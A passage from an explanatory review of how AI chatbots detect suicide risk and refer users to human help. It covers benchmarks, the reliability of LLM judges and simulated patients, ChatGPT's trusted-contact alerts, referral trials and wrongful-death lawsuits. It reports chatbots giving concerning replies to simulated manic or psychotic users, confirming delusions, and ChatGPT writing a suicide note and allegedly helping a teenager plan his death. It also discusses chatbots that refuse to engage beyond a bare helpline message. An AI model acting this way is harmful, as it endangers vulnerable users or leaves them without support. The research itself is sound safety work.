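The ratings rose as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user was manic or psychotic. Some conversations stayed safe, some got worse gradually, some went wrong almost at once, and some went wrong and then recovered. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average rating, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Roughly 500 of the 720 conversations with the eight models other than Sonnet 4.5 included at least one reply rated 7 or higher. Ordinary users would probably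 see far fewer such replies, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke them.

Those instructions also make the rise harder to interpret. The chatbots' safe behaviour may have weakened, or the simulated users may have pushed harder as they went on. Two further experiments suggest that both the user's pressure and the chatbot's own earlier replies matter. In one, the researchers took the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7, rewrote the user message just before it more calmly, and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning, so the chatbot's replies depended a good deal on the user's latest message.

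In the other experiment, the researchers left the user's message alone and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next five replies were less concerning, but only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Some of that improvement may have come from the simulated user, who was now responding to a better reply. A company that corrects one bad reply should therefore expect to correct others.

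An important limitation of the turn-by-turn ratings is that the judge rated each exchange without seeing the earlier ones. It would give "I'm here for you" much the same rating the sixth time as the first, even if the user had become suicidal in between. Weilnhammer and colleagues also had a judge rate whole conversations, and those ratings were closely related to the turn-by-turn ones.

Sonnet 4.5's lead also calls for some caution, because Anthropic's own models played the users and judged the conversations. When OpenAI's GPT-5 filled both roles, Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers repeated the test only for Sonnet 4.5. In a separate check, judges were more lenient when exactly the same model as the judge had written the reply.

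### Recognising risk without asking about it

K-Bench is the largest of these comparisons. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models from 14 providers in 125 configurations, each a combination of a model, its instructions and how much reasoning it does before replying. Every configuration had conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated patients. Of the patients, 160 were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or a combination of these, and 89 of those 160 were in imminent danger. GPT-4o scored the transcripts.

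| Score out of 100 | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgement | 99.8 | 77.0 | 100 |
| Risk exploration | 79.9 | 22.1 | 93.1 |
| Supportive conversation | 99.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Combined risk score | 89.7 | 52.4 | 96.1 |

Clinical judgement covers whether the chatbot recognised the risk and understood what it meant. Risk exploration covers whether the chatbot found out details such as how immediate the danger was, what had happened before, what was keeping the person safe and whether the person had looked for help. The combined risk score includes both. Nearly every configuration recognised risk and sounded supportive, so the configurations differed mainly in how well they explored the risk.

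The range makes the gap between models look wider than it usually is. The lowest exploration score probably belongs to IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Micro, which had by far the lowest combined risk scores, at 52 and 70. No other model had a combined risk score below 81, which suggests the rest scored at least about 60 on exploration. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score and Claude Fable 5 the best combined risk score. The published results include models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5. Vowels and colleagues add newer models to a public leaderboard, so the order at the top may already have changed.

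VERA-MH showed a similar pattern in older models. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used an early version with ten fictional people to simulate 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The judge found no serious failure to detect risk and no seriously unsupportive conversation. But in 45 conversations, the chatbot failed to check whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was safe, a failure the judge rated as having high potential for harm.

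Guiding people to human care went slightly worse, with a high-harm rating in 50 conversations:

| Main fault in guiding the person to human care | Conversations, of 90 |
|---|---|
| Did not both offer mental-health resources and encourage support from someone trusted | 21 |
| Named no specific, valid 24-hour crisis service | 11 |
| Did not stress emergency help and address barriers to it when danger was immediate | 10 |
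| Did not urge a person in immediate danger to be with someone | 7 |
| Did not urge a person in immediate danger to get somewhere safe or away from means of suicide | 1 |

Some of the fictional people were not at risk, so the failure rate among those who needed help was higher. But the judge rated this dimension more severely than clinicians did in 13.3% of comparisons and less severely in 5.3%, so clinicians would probably have counted somewhat fewer failures.

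A chatbot's failure to ask questions matters because the user's answers often determine which hand-over step is right. K-Bench's severity scale has four levels: none, low, high and imminent. Low risk means distress or passive thoughts with no plan or intent. Imminent risk means a clear intent, a plan, access to means, preparations or some other sign of immediate danger. A user who writes "I can't do this any more" could be at any of the four levels.

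Suppose 100 users send that message in similar conversations, and ten of them have a plan. If the chatbot asks nothing, all 100 conversations get the same score, so changing the escalation threshold cannot separate the ten from the rest. The system can alert someone about everybody, with 90 false alarms, or about nobody, with ten missed cases. Now suppose the chatbot asks users whether they have a plan, and eight of the ten say yes, along with two of the other 90 who misunderstand the question. Acting on those answers would leave two false alarms and two missed cases.

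A general instruction to act like a therapist may not be enough to make a model explore risk better. Vowels and colleagues compared plain instructions with a prompt that told the model to be warm, listen first and ask short questions. With that prompt, the combined risk score rose in 24 of 61 comparisons and fell in 37. The prompt also told models to let risk emerge naturally instead of screening for it, so an instruction to ask directly might have worked better. More reasoning before each reply didn't help on average either, and it lowered the score in 21 of 30 comparisons. The effects varied so much between models that a company would have to test the exact configuration it plans to release.

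A high K-Bench score also doesn't guarantee a good hand-over. Some conversations reached the 20-turn limit while the chatbot was still asking about one of several risks, before it got to safety planning or referral. The scoring rules count steps a conversation never reached as not applicable, so the chatbot loses no points for them.

### Clinicians disagree about severity

To check the judge, Vowels and colleagues had six clinicians rate 151 transcripts, with at least three rating each one. The clinicians nearly always agreed about whether a chatbot had shown good clinical judgement. But two clinicians rating the severity of a patient's suicide risk chose the same level only 65.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for self-harm.

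Most disagreements about severity were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent. The difference between those two could easily determine whether a system urges someone to call a crisis line or immediately alerts another person. Agreement on suicidal patients was probably lower than 65.7%, because that figure includes transcripts with no suicide risk, which should be easier to rate.

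Dann and colleagues found fairly good agreement between an intake officer and a psychologist on risk of harm, but their measure counted near misses as partial agreement. Exact agreement is a stricter test, and it is the relevant one when each risk level leads to a different action.

Clinicians can also disagree about what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 single replies from four models. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers often treat 0.40 as a minimum. Agreement was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm.

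Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities, which the researchers summarise as putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, and taking account of the person's culture. A psychiatrist who puts safety first may want an early referral, while another may fear that it would end the conversation. Averaging their ratings would produce a policy that neither supports.

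The clinicians in the VERA-MH study agreed much better, with a chance-corrected score of 0.77. The narrow questions and careful training probably helped. But all six raters worked for Spring Health, so they may have shared rules and habits. They still disagreed in 34% of comparisons about guidance to human care. Across all five dimensions, the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

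No test can establish a single "correct" threshold for suicide risk just by asking clinicians, because clinicians disagree. If a company decided to alert someone whenever risk was imminent, which users that covered would depend on which clinician labelled the examples. A chatbot that copied one K-Bench clinician perfectly would, on average, match another clinician's severity rating in only about two-thirds of cases.

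Better definitions could remove some of this disagreement. "Has a plan and has the means at home" is easier to apply consistently than "imminent". The rest seems to come from clinicians tolerating different levels of risk, which more labels won't resolve. The company has to choose what level of risk to tolerate, and it should state that level.

### How far to trust the judges

The automated judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus more closely than the clinicians agreed with each other. K-Bench's judge matched the consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. In the VERA-MH study, the judge's agreement with the consensus was 0.81, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians.

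This comparison favours the judge, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks, making it easier to match than one clinician. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as just another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it. That supports the more modest conclusion that the judge was about as consistent as an additional clinician. But it caught only 77% to 85% of the serious faults in the clinicians' consensus, depending on the model used as the judge.

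K-Bench's percentages are also not corrected for chance, which makes the judge look more accurate on items where nearly every chatbot deserves full marks. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), another benchmark, the judge agreed with two experts on whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful in 78% to 87% of 100 conversations, but agreement after correction for chance was only 0.33 to 0.39. K-Bench's 94.2% also covers all 151 transcripts, apparently including those the team had used to adjust the judge's instructions.

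In SIM-VAIL, the judge had a low standard to meet because the doctors did not agree closely with each other. Ratings of the same exchange had a correlation of 0.41 between two doctors and 0.49 between a doctor and the judge. Most of the 27 doctors were general practitioners or had not disclosed a specialty. Psychiatrists might have agreed more closely, although the three in Jafari's study did not.

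### How far to trust the simulated patients

Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients' language with 50 real conversations between people and Amanda, a voice-based chatbot. They split both sets of transcripts into pieces of about 20 words, used software to measure how similar the pieces were, and found substantial overlap. However, the original studies had excluded anyone who showed signs of risk, so the team compared the real conversations only with simulated patients who were not at risk. The comparison therefore gives no direct evidence that K-Bench's suicidal patients talk like real suicidal people, which is the similarity that matters most for a hand-over.

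Clinicians in the VERA-MH study found the simulated users mostly realistic as patients but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote, partly because they repeated themselves. Each simulated user was meant to show a set level of openness about suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched that level only 36.5% of the time. This weakens the test for users who only hint at suicidal thoughts, which should be the hardest cases. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said, which seems to reduce the repetition.

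In SIM-VAIL, doctors gave 80% of the exchanges one of the top two ratings for realism. But they saw only one message and reply at a time, so they could not tell whether a whole conversation developed realistically. A more basic problem, according to Belli and colleagues, is that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people may write to a chatbot quite differently.

Simulated patients may also make asking look more effective than it is. Their instructions include their plans and history, and revealing these has no consequences for them. A real person may deny having a plan because they are ashamed or afraid that someone will call the police. Further research could vary how often simulated patients give false answers and see whether the ranking of chatbots changes.

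All three benchmarks also test models without the apps around them, leaving out crisis banners, stored memories of earlier chats and human reviewers. A finished product could therefore be safer or less safe than the model's score suggests. None of the benchmarks shows whether users of a higher-scoring chatbot are more likely to reach help.

Each benchmark also has commercial ties. All the researchers in the VERA-MH validation study worked for Spring Health and held shares in it. Kivira Health, a British company, paid for the engineering of K-Bench, and its chief technology officer, Matthew Vowels, co-led the study with his wife, Laura Vowels. Microsoft's AI division funded the doctors' ratings for SIM-VAIL, employs one of the study's lead researchers and pays another as a consultant. The study did not test Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

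Outsiders can check for bias in VERA-MH because its code and the validation study's conversations are public. But developers can also train a model to do well with its 100 known characters. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's patients and transcripts secret to prevent this, so other researchers can't inspect the cases or repeat the scoring.

### Risk that builds up over weeks

K-Bench tests a single conversation, and VERA-MH treats each conversation as independent. Neither can show whether a chatbot would detect that a woman who has talked to it most nights for two months is sleeping less and has stopped seeing friends.

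In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated therapy sessions between 15 fictional patients with alcohol use disorder and six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. They ran 369 sessions in total. Software rated each patient's hopelessness and confidence on a five-point scale and updated the ratings in response to what the agent said. When a patient was in crisis, the researchers checked whether the agent assessed the danger, calmed the situation, recommended emergency services and asked for a human to be consulted. They found that agents sometimes failed to reduce suicide risk and sometimes confirmed patients' delusions.

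Tracking hopelessness could reveal a user's slow decline before any crisis, but the software always has a current value for hopelessness only in a simulation.

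## How a hand-over is made and whether people accept it

Flagging that a user needs human care helps only if it puts them in touch with another person. There is far less evidence about this hand-over than about detection.

### How ChatGPT alerts a trusted contact

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature alerts someone the user has chosen. OpenAI described it when it launched the feature in May 2026, and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adds some details:

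1. An adult with a personal account nominates one other adult in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Otherwise the feature stays off.
3. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. The user sees a notice that OpenAI may alert the contact, with encouragement to reach out to the contact first and some suggested ways to start.
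5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

The notice appears before any human has checked the flag. It gives the user a chance to call the contact themselves, which may be the best outcome. But even if the reviewers dismiss a mistaken flag, the user has already learned that a stranger may read the conversation, so they may confide less next time.

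The alert contains only the general reason, that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, and a request to check in. OpenAI leaves out transcripts and other details to protect the user's privacy. If the man who wrote a letter to each member of his family had nominated his brother as his contact, the brother would learn that suicide had come up but would have to ask to find out about the letters. OpenAI advises contacts to find a private moment and be calm and direct.

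An hour is quick for a human review, but it could be too slow for someone in immediate danger, and the contact may be asleep when the alert arrives. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone.

In September 2026, the American broadcaster NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature and reported that it was hard to find and could be challenging for someone in crisis to set up (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). Setup requires another person to accept an invitation, so users need to do it while they are well.

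Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives figures for how many users have a trusted contact or how many alerts the company has sent. The number of users with a contact matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 users need someone to check on them tonight and 100 of them have a contact in place. If the system flags 80 of those 100, the reviewers confirm 72 and three-quarters of the contacts respond in time, 54 people get help. Flagging all 100 would raise that to about 68, while doubling the number of users with a contact instead would raise it to 108.

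Some users may have nobody to nominate. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental-health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Two in five reported having no one they trusted to talk to, and 62.4% had turned to AI partly because they did not want to burden or worry another person. People in the second group may not want to nominate anyone, even if they know whom they would choose.

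### Alerts to parents, and two other designs

OpenAI's alerts to parents, by contrast, are on by default for linked accounts, though the parent can opt out, so they should reach a larger share of eligible users. But the teenager does not choose who is told about the crisis, and sometimes the parent is part of the problem.

The same difficulty arises among adults. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental-health crisis. In 40% of cases, the trigger was a distressing event involving another person, such as a partner's infidelity or a family fight. One respondent was distressed about being LGBTQ+ in a homophobic area and had not yet come out to family or friends. An alert to the parents of a teenager in that position could prompt questions the teenager isn't ready to answer.

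In 2017, Koko, an app on which people post about their troubles and other users reply, used a classifier to check each post for signs of a crisis. If the classifier was less than 95% confident, three trained moderators judged the post, taking 77 seconds on average. The app then asked the person what was wrong and let them answer that it had misunderstood. It did not alert friends or relatives. Koko's moderators read only a short post, so their speed is not directly comparable with OpenAI's target, but it suggests that human review can take less than an hour if enough reviewers are on duty.

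Insel's *Chatbot Safety* describes a study by Slingshot of 20,000 real conversations with its dedicated mental-health agent, Ash. A language model marked 800 of the conversations as high-risk, and Ash's own classifier had caught 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the rest and considered 80 to be high-risk, but Ash had still given an appropriate crisis response in 77 of them, leaving three misses. This is reassuring about Ash's replies, but a good reply counted as a success whether or not the user then contacted anyone.

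### Naming a helpline and making a warm transfer

When ChatGPT suggests a helpline, the listing comes from ThroughLine, a partner that supplies local services, and the user can contact the helpline with one click. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the company does not share the conversation with the helpline, and the counsellor cannot see the user's account. This protects the user's privacy, but the user has to explain their situation again to a stranger. If the line is busy, OpenAI advises users to keep trying or to switch to text or chat.

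In a warm transfer, a human joins or takes over the conversation while the user is still in it. A chatbot could ask whether the user wants to talk to a counsellor now, explain what the counsellor would see, pass on a short summary that the user has approved, and stay until the counsellor answers. The user would not have to leave the app, redial or explain everything twice.

Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out that showing a hotline link has become the standard "safe response" although there is little evidence that it works. He wants warm hand-overs to crisis services, and navigators who book appointments for people. He cites no trial of a warm transfer from a chatbot. The closest evidence is the Link-me trial, in which support that included human navigators gave severely distressed patients only a small, short-lived benefit.

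A warm transfer would also be expensive, because it needs counsellors who are free at that moment and an agreement with a service in every country where the chatbot operates. It mainly helps people who would accept help if it were easier to get, and does less for those who do not want to talk to a counsellor at all.

### How many people follow a referral

The best-known trial of online referrals, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019), studied 1,580 users of the app Koko whose posts it had classified as showing a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The app then asked half of them how likely they were to use one, and only 21.8% answered "very likely".

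The others in that half saw a menu of common reasons for not using a crisis service:

| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Just want to chat | 53.1% |
| Don't want the police called | 42.5% |
| Thoughts are too intense | 30.7% |
| Don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Don't have a phone | 13.7% |

When people tapped a reason, the app showed a short, sympathetic answer. Those who feared the police, for instance, read that fewer than 1% of calls to a crisis line lead to an emergency visit. Several hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services.

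| | List only | List, question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged | 805 | 775 |
| Replied to the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Used a service, share of those who replied | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Used a service, share of all flagged | 16.1% | 20.5% |

The last row is calculated on the assumption that nobody who ignored the follow-up had used a service. The app would then have to show the extra messages to about 23 people for one more of them to contact a service. That is a good result for a few sentences of text that cost almost nothing to show.

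The result has some weaknesses. Nobody verified that the users had contacted a service, and Robert Morris, one of the researchers, co-founded Koko. The trial also can't separate the effect of the answers from the effect of asking people whether they would seek help. In both groups, more than three times as many people reported using a crisis text line as a suicide hotline. Koko's users were mostly young and already typing, so a chatbot's users may have the same preference.

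About a third of the flagged users in the trial told the app that they were not in crisis themselves. Roughly half of these said that it had misread their post, and the rest had been writing about someone else. Yet among those who said the app had misread their post and who replied to the follow-up, 40.7% reported using a crisis service. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been real crises that users denied, perhaps for the same reasons that put others off calling. A system that stops offering help as soon as a user denies being in crisis would miss these people.

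A Dutch trial of the same idea did not find the same benefit. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who had taken an anonymous test on a helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and were not inclined to contact the helpline. Half received a message tailored to their main reason for not contacting it, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The other half received general advice. Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message and 35.7% of those who got general advice clicked a link to the helpline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did make people rate themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later.

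The Dutch researchers recorded whether people clicked straight after the message, while Koko relied on people's own reports from later in the day. Tailored messages may take some hours to have an effect, or Koko's positive result may be partly due to who replied.

Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch test go on to the page about contacting the helpline, although 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts. In the trial, about a third of each group clicked through, even though the researchers had excluded the people keenest to call. Volunteers for a study may be more willing to click through than other visitors, but everyone who finished the trial also had to choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". If having to choose explains the increase, the layout of the screen may matter more than the wording of the message.

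The most common reason for holding back in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough". Everyone who chose it had scored above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 27.7% of people gave a similar reason for turning to AI. A chatbot could respond by telling the user that people with similar problems call crisis lines, and that callers do not have to be in immediate danger.

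More people drop out after the call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes an American study in which Gould and colleagues interviewed 376 people who had called the national crisis line. Of the callers in crisis whom the line had referred to mental-health care, 44% went on to use it. People with health insurance and those already in treatment were more likely to do so. A conversation with a counsellor may be valuable in itself, but a company should not assume that a user who calls a helpline will go on to treatment.

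### What users say they want

Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank, from best to worst, six ways a chatbot could respond to a user who disclosed thoughts of suicide and said that part of them wanted to act. Just over half of the respondents had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Their favourite response was to acknowledge what the user had said and then show standard crisis resources. Respondents disagreed most about connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

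Three of the six responses offered resources or a hand-over, and three kept the user talking to the chatbot. The researchers combined each person's rankings into one score:

preference for a hand-over = average rank of the three talking responses − average rank of the three hand-over responses

First place counts as 1 and last place as 6, so the score runs from −3 to +3. A positive score means a preference for a hand-over. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had them, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk.

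The people most likely to need a hand-over were the least keen on one, though their score of +0.07 means they were neutral on average, not opposed. The score combines showing a phone number with connecting the user to a human, so it can't show which of these made them less keen. People were also imagining a crisis, so they might choose differently in a real one.

Some of the reluctance has practical causes. About one in five people in the survey had turned to AI because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could watch him if the carer went into hospital. A chatbot might help that person more by asking what makes the call difficult and who could step in at home than by giving a better phone number.

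Whether people act on a chatbot's suggestion to seek help may depend on whom it recommends. Varadarajan and colleagues found that 89.1% of people had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, but found no clear link between such suggestions and whether people reported contacting a professional. People who more often received suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00).

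These associations rely on people's memories of a whole year, so they do not prove that suggesting a friend works better. Chatbots may suggest friends mainly to users who mention having some. Most of the people surveyed were also already in care, so a professional referral had less to add. The odds ratio for contacting a professional was 1.09, but the plausible range went up to 1.86, so a useful effect remains possible.

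In the smaller survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 60% of people took a constructive step after talking to the chatbot. They tried a coping skill it had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend, relative or other peer (18%). None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One person was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and eventually went to sleep.

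That result of zero among 53 people is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Only four of the 53 had been actively suicidal at the time, so the survey provides almost no evidence about whether suicidal users call helplines. The Koko trial included many more actively suicidal people, and a fair number of them reported using a crisis service.

### The dispute over bare referrals

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that some chatbots respond to a crisis in a way that mainly protects their makers from legal liability. These chatbots refuse to engage and give a standard helpline message. A teenager who is describing their distress for the first time may take this as a rejection and not try again. Someone who has had a bad experience with a helpline, or can't afford the service offered, may get no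 help.

Kaveladze and colleagues propose that chatbots should act more like community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders who have learned to recognise a crisis and guide people to care. The chatbot would ask directly about the level of risk, keep supporting the user during the referral, and look for a next step that the user is willing to take. It might help them make a safety plan or practise a call to a crisis line. They still want chatbots to recommend emergency care when the situation calls for it, even if the user objects, and they want stricter safeguards for younger children.

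The article makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment, and several of its authors have a stake in its argument. Seven of the 14 worked for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, while preparing the article. The article suggests that governments should protect developers from liability if their chatbots follow agreed guidelines, which could benefit Microsoft. Two other authors work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. Another is an unpaid adviser to Koko and a co-founder of a company called Navi. The article also cites the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, most of whom also co-wrote the article, so the two are not independent.

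Still, there is a good case for referring people promptly. A user may close the window at any moment, and a helpline number in the first reply gives them a chance to see it before they do. Low uptake is a weak objection when more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT. If only one in 20 contacted a helpline, that would be over 50,000 people.

Longer conversations with a chatbot may also be risky for suicidal users. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 66.7% of people with recent thoughts of killing themselves reported that an AI had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. The figure was 44.1% among everyone else. Chatbots may not have caused this difference, since people in more distress may bring up more dangerous subjects. But it is a reason to doubt that suicidal users can safely keep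 talking to a chatbot until they feel ready to call someone. In the simulations by Bentley and colleagues, chatbots were supportive but often failed to check whether the person was safe, so a longer conversation might not include the questions that Kaveladze and colleagues want.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can refer someone promptly and still offer other support. A reply to the man with the letters could acknowledge what he has written, give him a crisis number, and ask whether he is alone and whether he plans to act tonight. If he won't call the number, the chatbot could help him write two lines to his brother. If he has a plan and the means to carry it out, emergency help should come first.

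The woman whose sleep and social life have been getting worse for two months needs a slower hand-over. A chatbot could help her write a short summary of what has changed, which she could correct and take to her doctor. One person in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues used AI to organise their thoughts before therapy, though they found it hard to stop using it.

The main disagreement is over what happens when a chatbot keeps talking after giving the user a number to call. The user may become calm enough to call somebody or feel just well enough not to bother. Ajmani and colleagues heard from one person who calmed down with a chatbot's help and called their regular therapist in the morning, but 16% of their respondents simply went to sleep. A company could find out which is more common by randomly varying how its chatbot continues the conversation and asking users the next day whether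 they had talked to anyone.

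## The harm done by false alarms and by missed cases

How readily an AI companion should hand users over to human care depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed case can end in death. A false alarm may only irritate the user, but at worst it can put them in a psychiatric ward against their will. Researchers have measured some of these harms carefully but have hardly measured others.

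### Two deaths

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health-policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known she was suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the nearly 1,800 pages of ChatGPT conversations that the friend found on Rottenberg's laptop months later. Rottenberg had used ChatGPT mostly for tasks like finding recipes and applying for jobs, but had also given it a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry.

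When Laura Reiley's daughter told Harry, a ChatGPT persona, about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan, which included seeing a professional, writing a safety plan and calling the 988 crisis line. ChatGPT recognised the risk and named suitable help, but according to Reiley it never assessed how likely her daughter was to make an attempt. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time she asked. Her request was a very clear sign of preparation, but nobody who knew her heard about it.

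Rottenberg already had a therapist and parents who were trying to help, so she probably most needed help telling them about her suicidal thoughts. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who reviewed the log for NPR, would have explored why Rottenberg did not want to talk to her therapist about them. In an essay that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Reiley points out that when a patient mentions suicidal thoughts, a therapist usually interrupts the session to go through a checklist and make a safety plan. Her daughter's therapist had no reason to start that procedure.

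Reiley believes that without ChatGPT her daughter, Rottenberg, would have confided in someone and might still be alive. The log doesn't show whether she is right. Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of her illness and might have told nobody. Whether she ever contacted 988 is unclear. Her parents decided not to sue. OpenAI told NPR that it has kept strengthening ChatGPT's responses.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents filed the lawsuit mentioned earlier, which alleges that ChatGPT referred to suicide 1,275 times. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of Raine's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT then helped him plan his death.

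OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argues that he got around its safeguards and failed to heed warnings, and that other people failed to respond to "his obvious signs of distress", according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else, including Raine himself for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to work.

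Each side's figures come from its own filing, but neither set suggests that the system failed to notice the risk. If both are roughly right, OpenAI's software detected the risk hundreds of times and ChatGPT recommended help about half as often, but no alert went to Adam Raine's parents. OpenAI introduced parental controls only after his death. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said in its answer that Raine had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. If so, another suggestion to talk to someone might have achieved little, and an alert from the company would at least have been harder to overlook.

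Other families have made similar allegations. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports a Canadian mother's lawsuit, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These cases show how a hand-over can fail but not how often it does, because families and reporters hear about conversations that came before a death far more often than about those after which someone called a friend and lived.

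### How much a hand-over would have helped

A missed case harms the user only as much as a hand-over to human care would have helped them.

The best evidence of that benefit concerns people who have already attempted suicide. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* pooled trials of short treatments and follow-up contacts, which a service can offer without admitting anyone, and found that they lowered the odds of another attempt by 28% over about ten months. If 16 in 100 people would otherwise have made another attempt, about 12 would do so with this help. After a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, although the researchers doubted that the correction was reliable here.

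*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after a call. Several compared the same callers before and after, but people tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better soon without the call. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, also found initial support for crisis lines but called the research limited.

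A correct flag may not lead to any help. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested Sona, a dedicated mental-health chatbot, with clinicians standing by. In the second phase, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used it. The system alerted a clinician if someone reported any recent thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm on the PHQ-9, or if a classifier found signs of danger in a finished conversation. The clinician then tried to contact the person, on average within 12 minutes.

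Over 30 days, 172 people set off 284 alerts, and clinicians never reached 99 of those people. One participant set off an alert at the start of the study but did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later, the same person set off another alert, answered by text, and described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The software had flagged the right person the first time and the staff had reacted quickly, but because they could not reach the participant, the result for that person was much the same as if the software had missed them.

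### Unwanted messages and lost trust

Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it probably does little harm the first time. But a user who sees the same number after every sad remark may learn to skip it, and then ignore it when they need help. No study seems to have measured this. In a survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 52.8% of respondents had never tried a helpline, so many users have no good experience of one to offset the annoyance.

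Developers also have to decide what the chatbot does when a user refuses a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) points out that initial refusals are to be expected, yet current laws and test frameworks don't specify how a chatbot should respond. Repeating the referral every few messages could drive away a user who is merely sad, but dropping it could leave a suicidal user without help.

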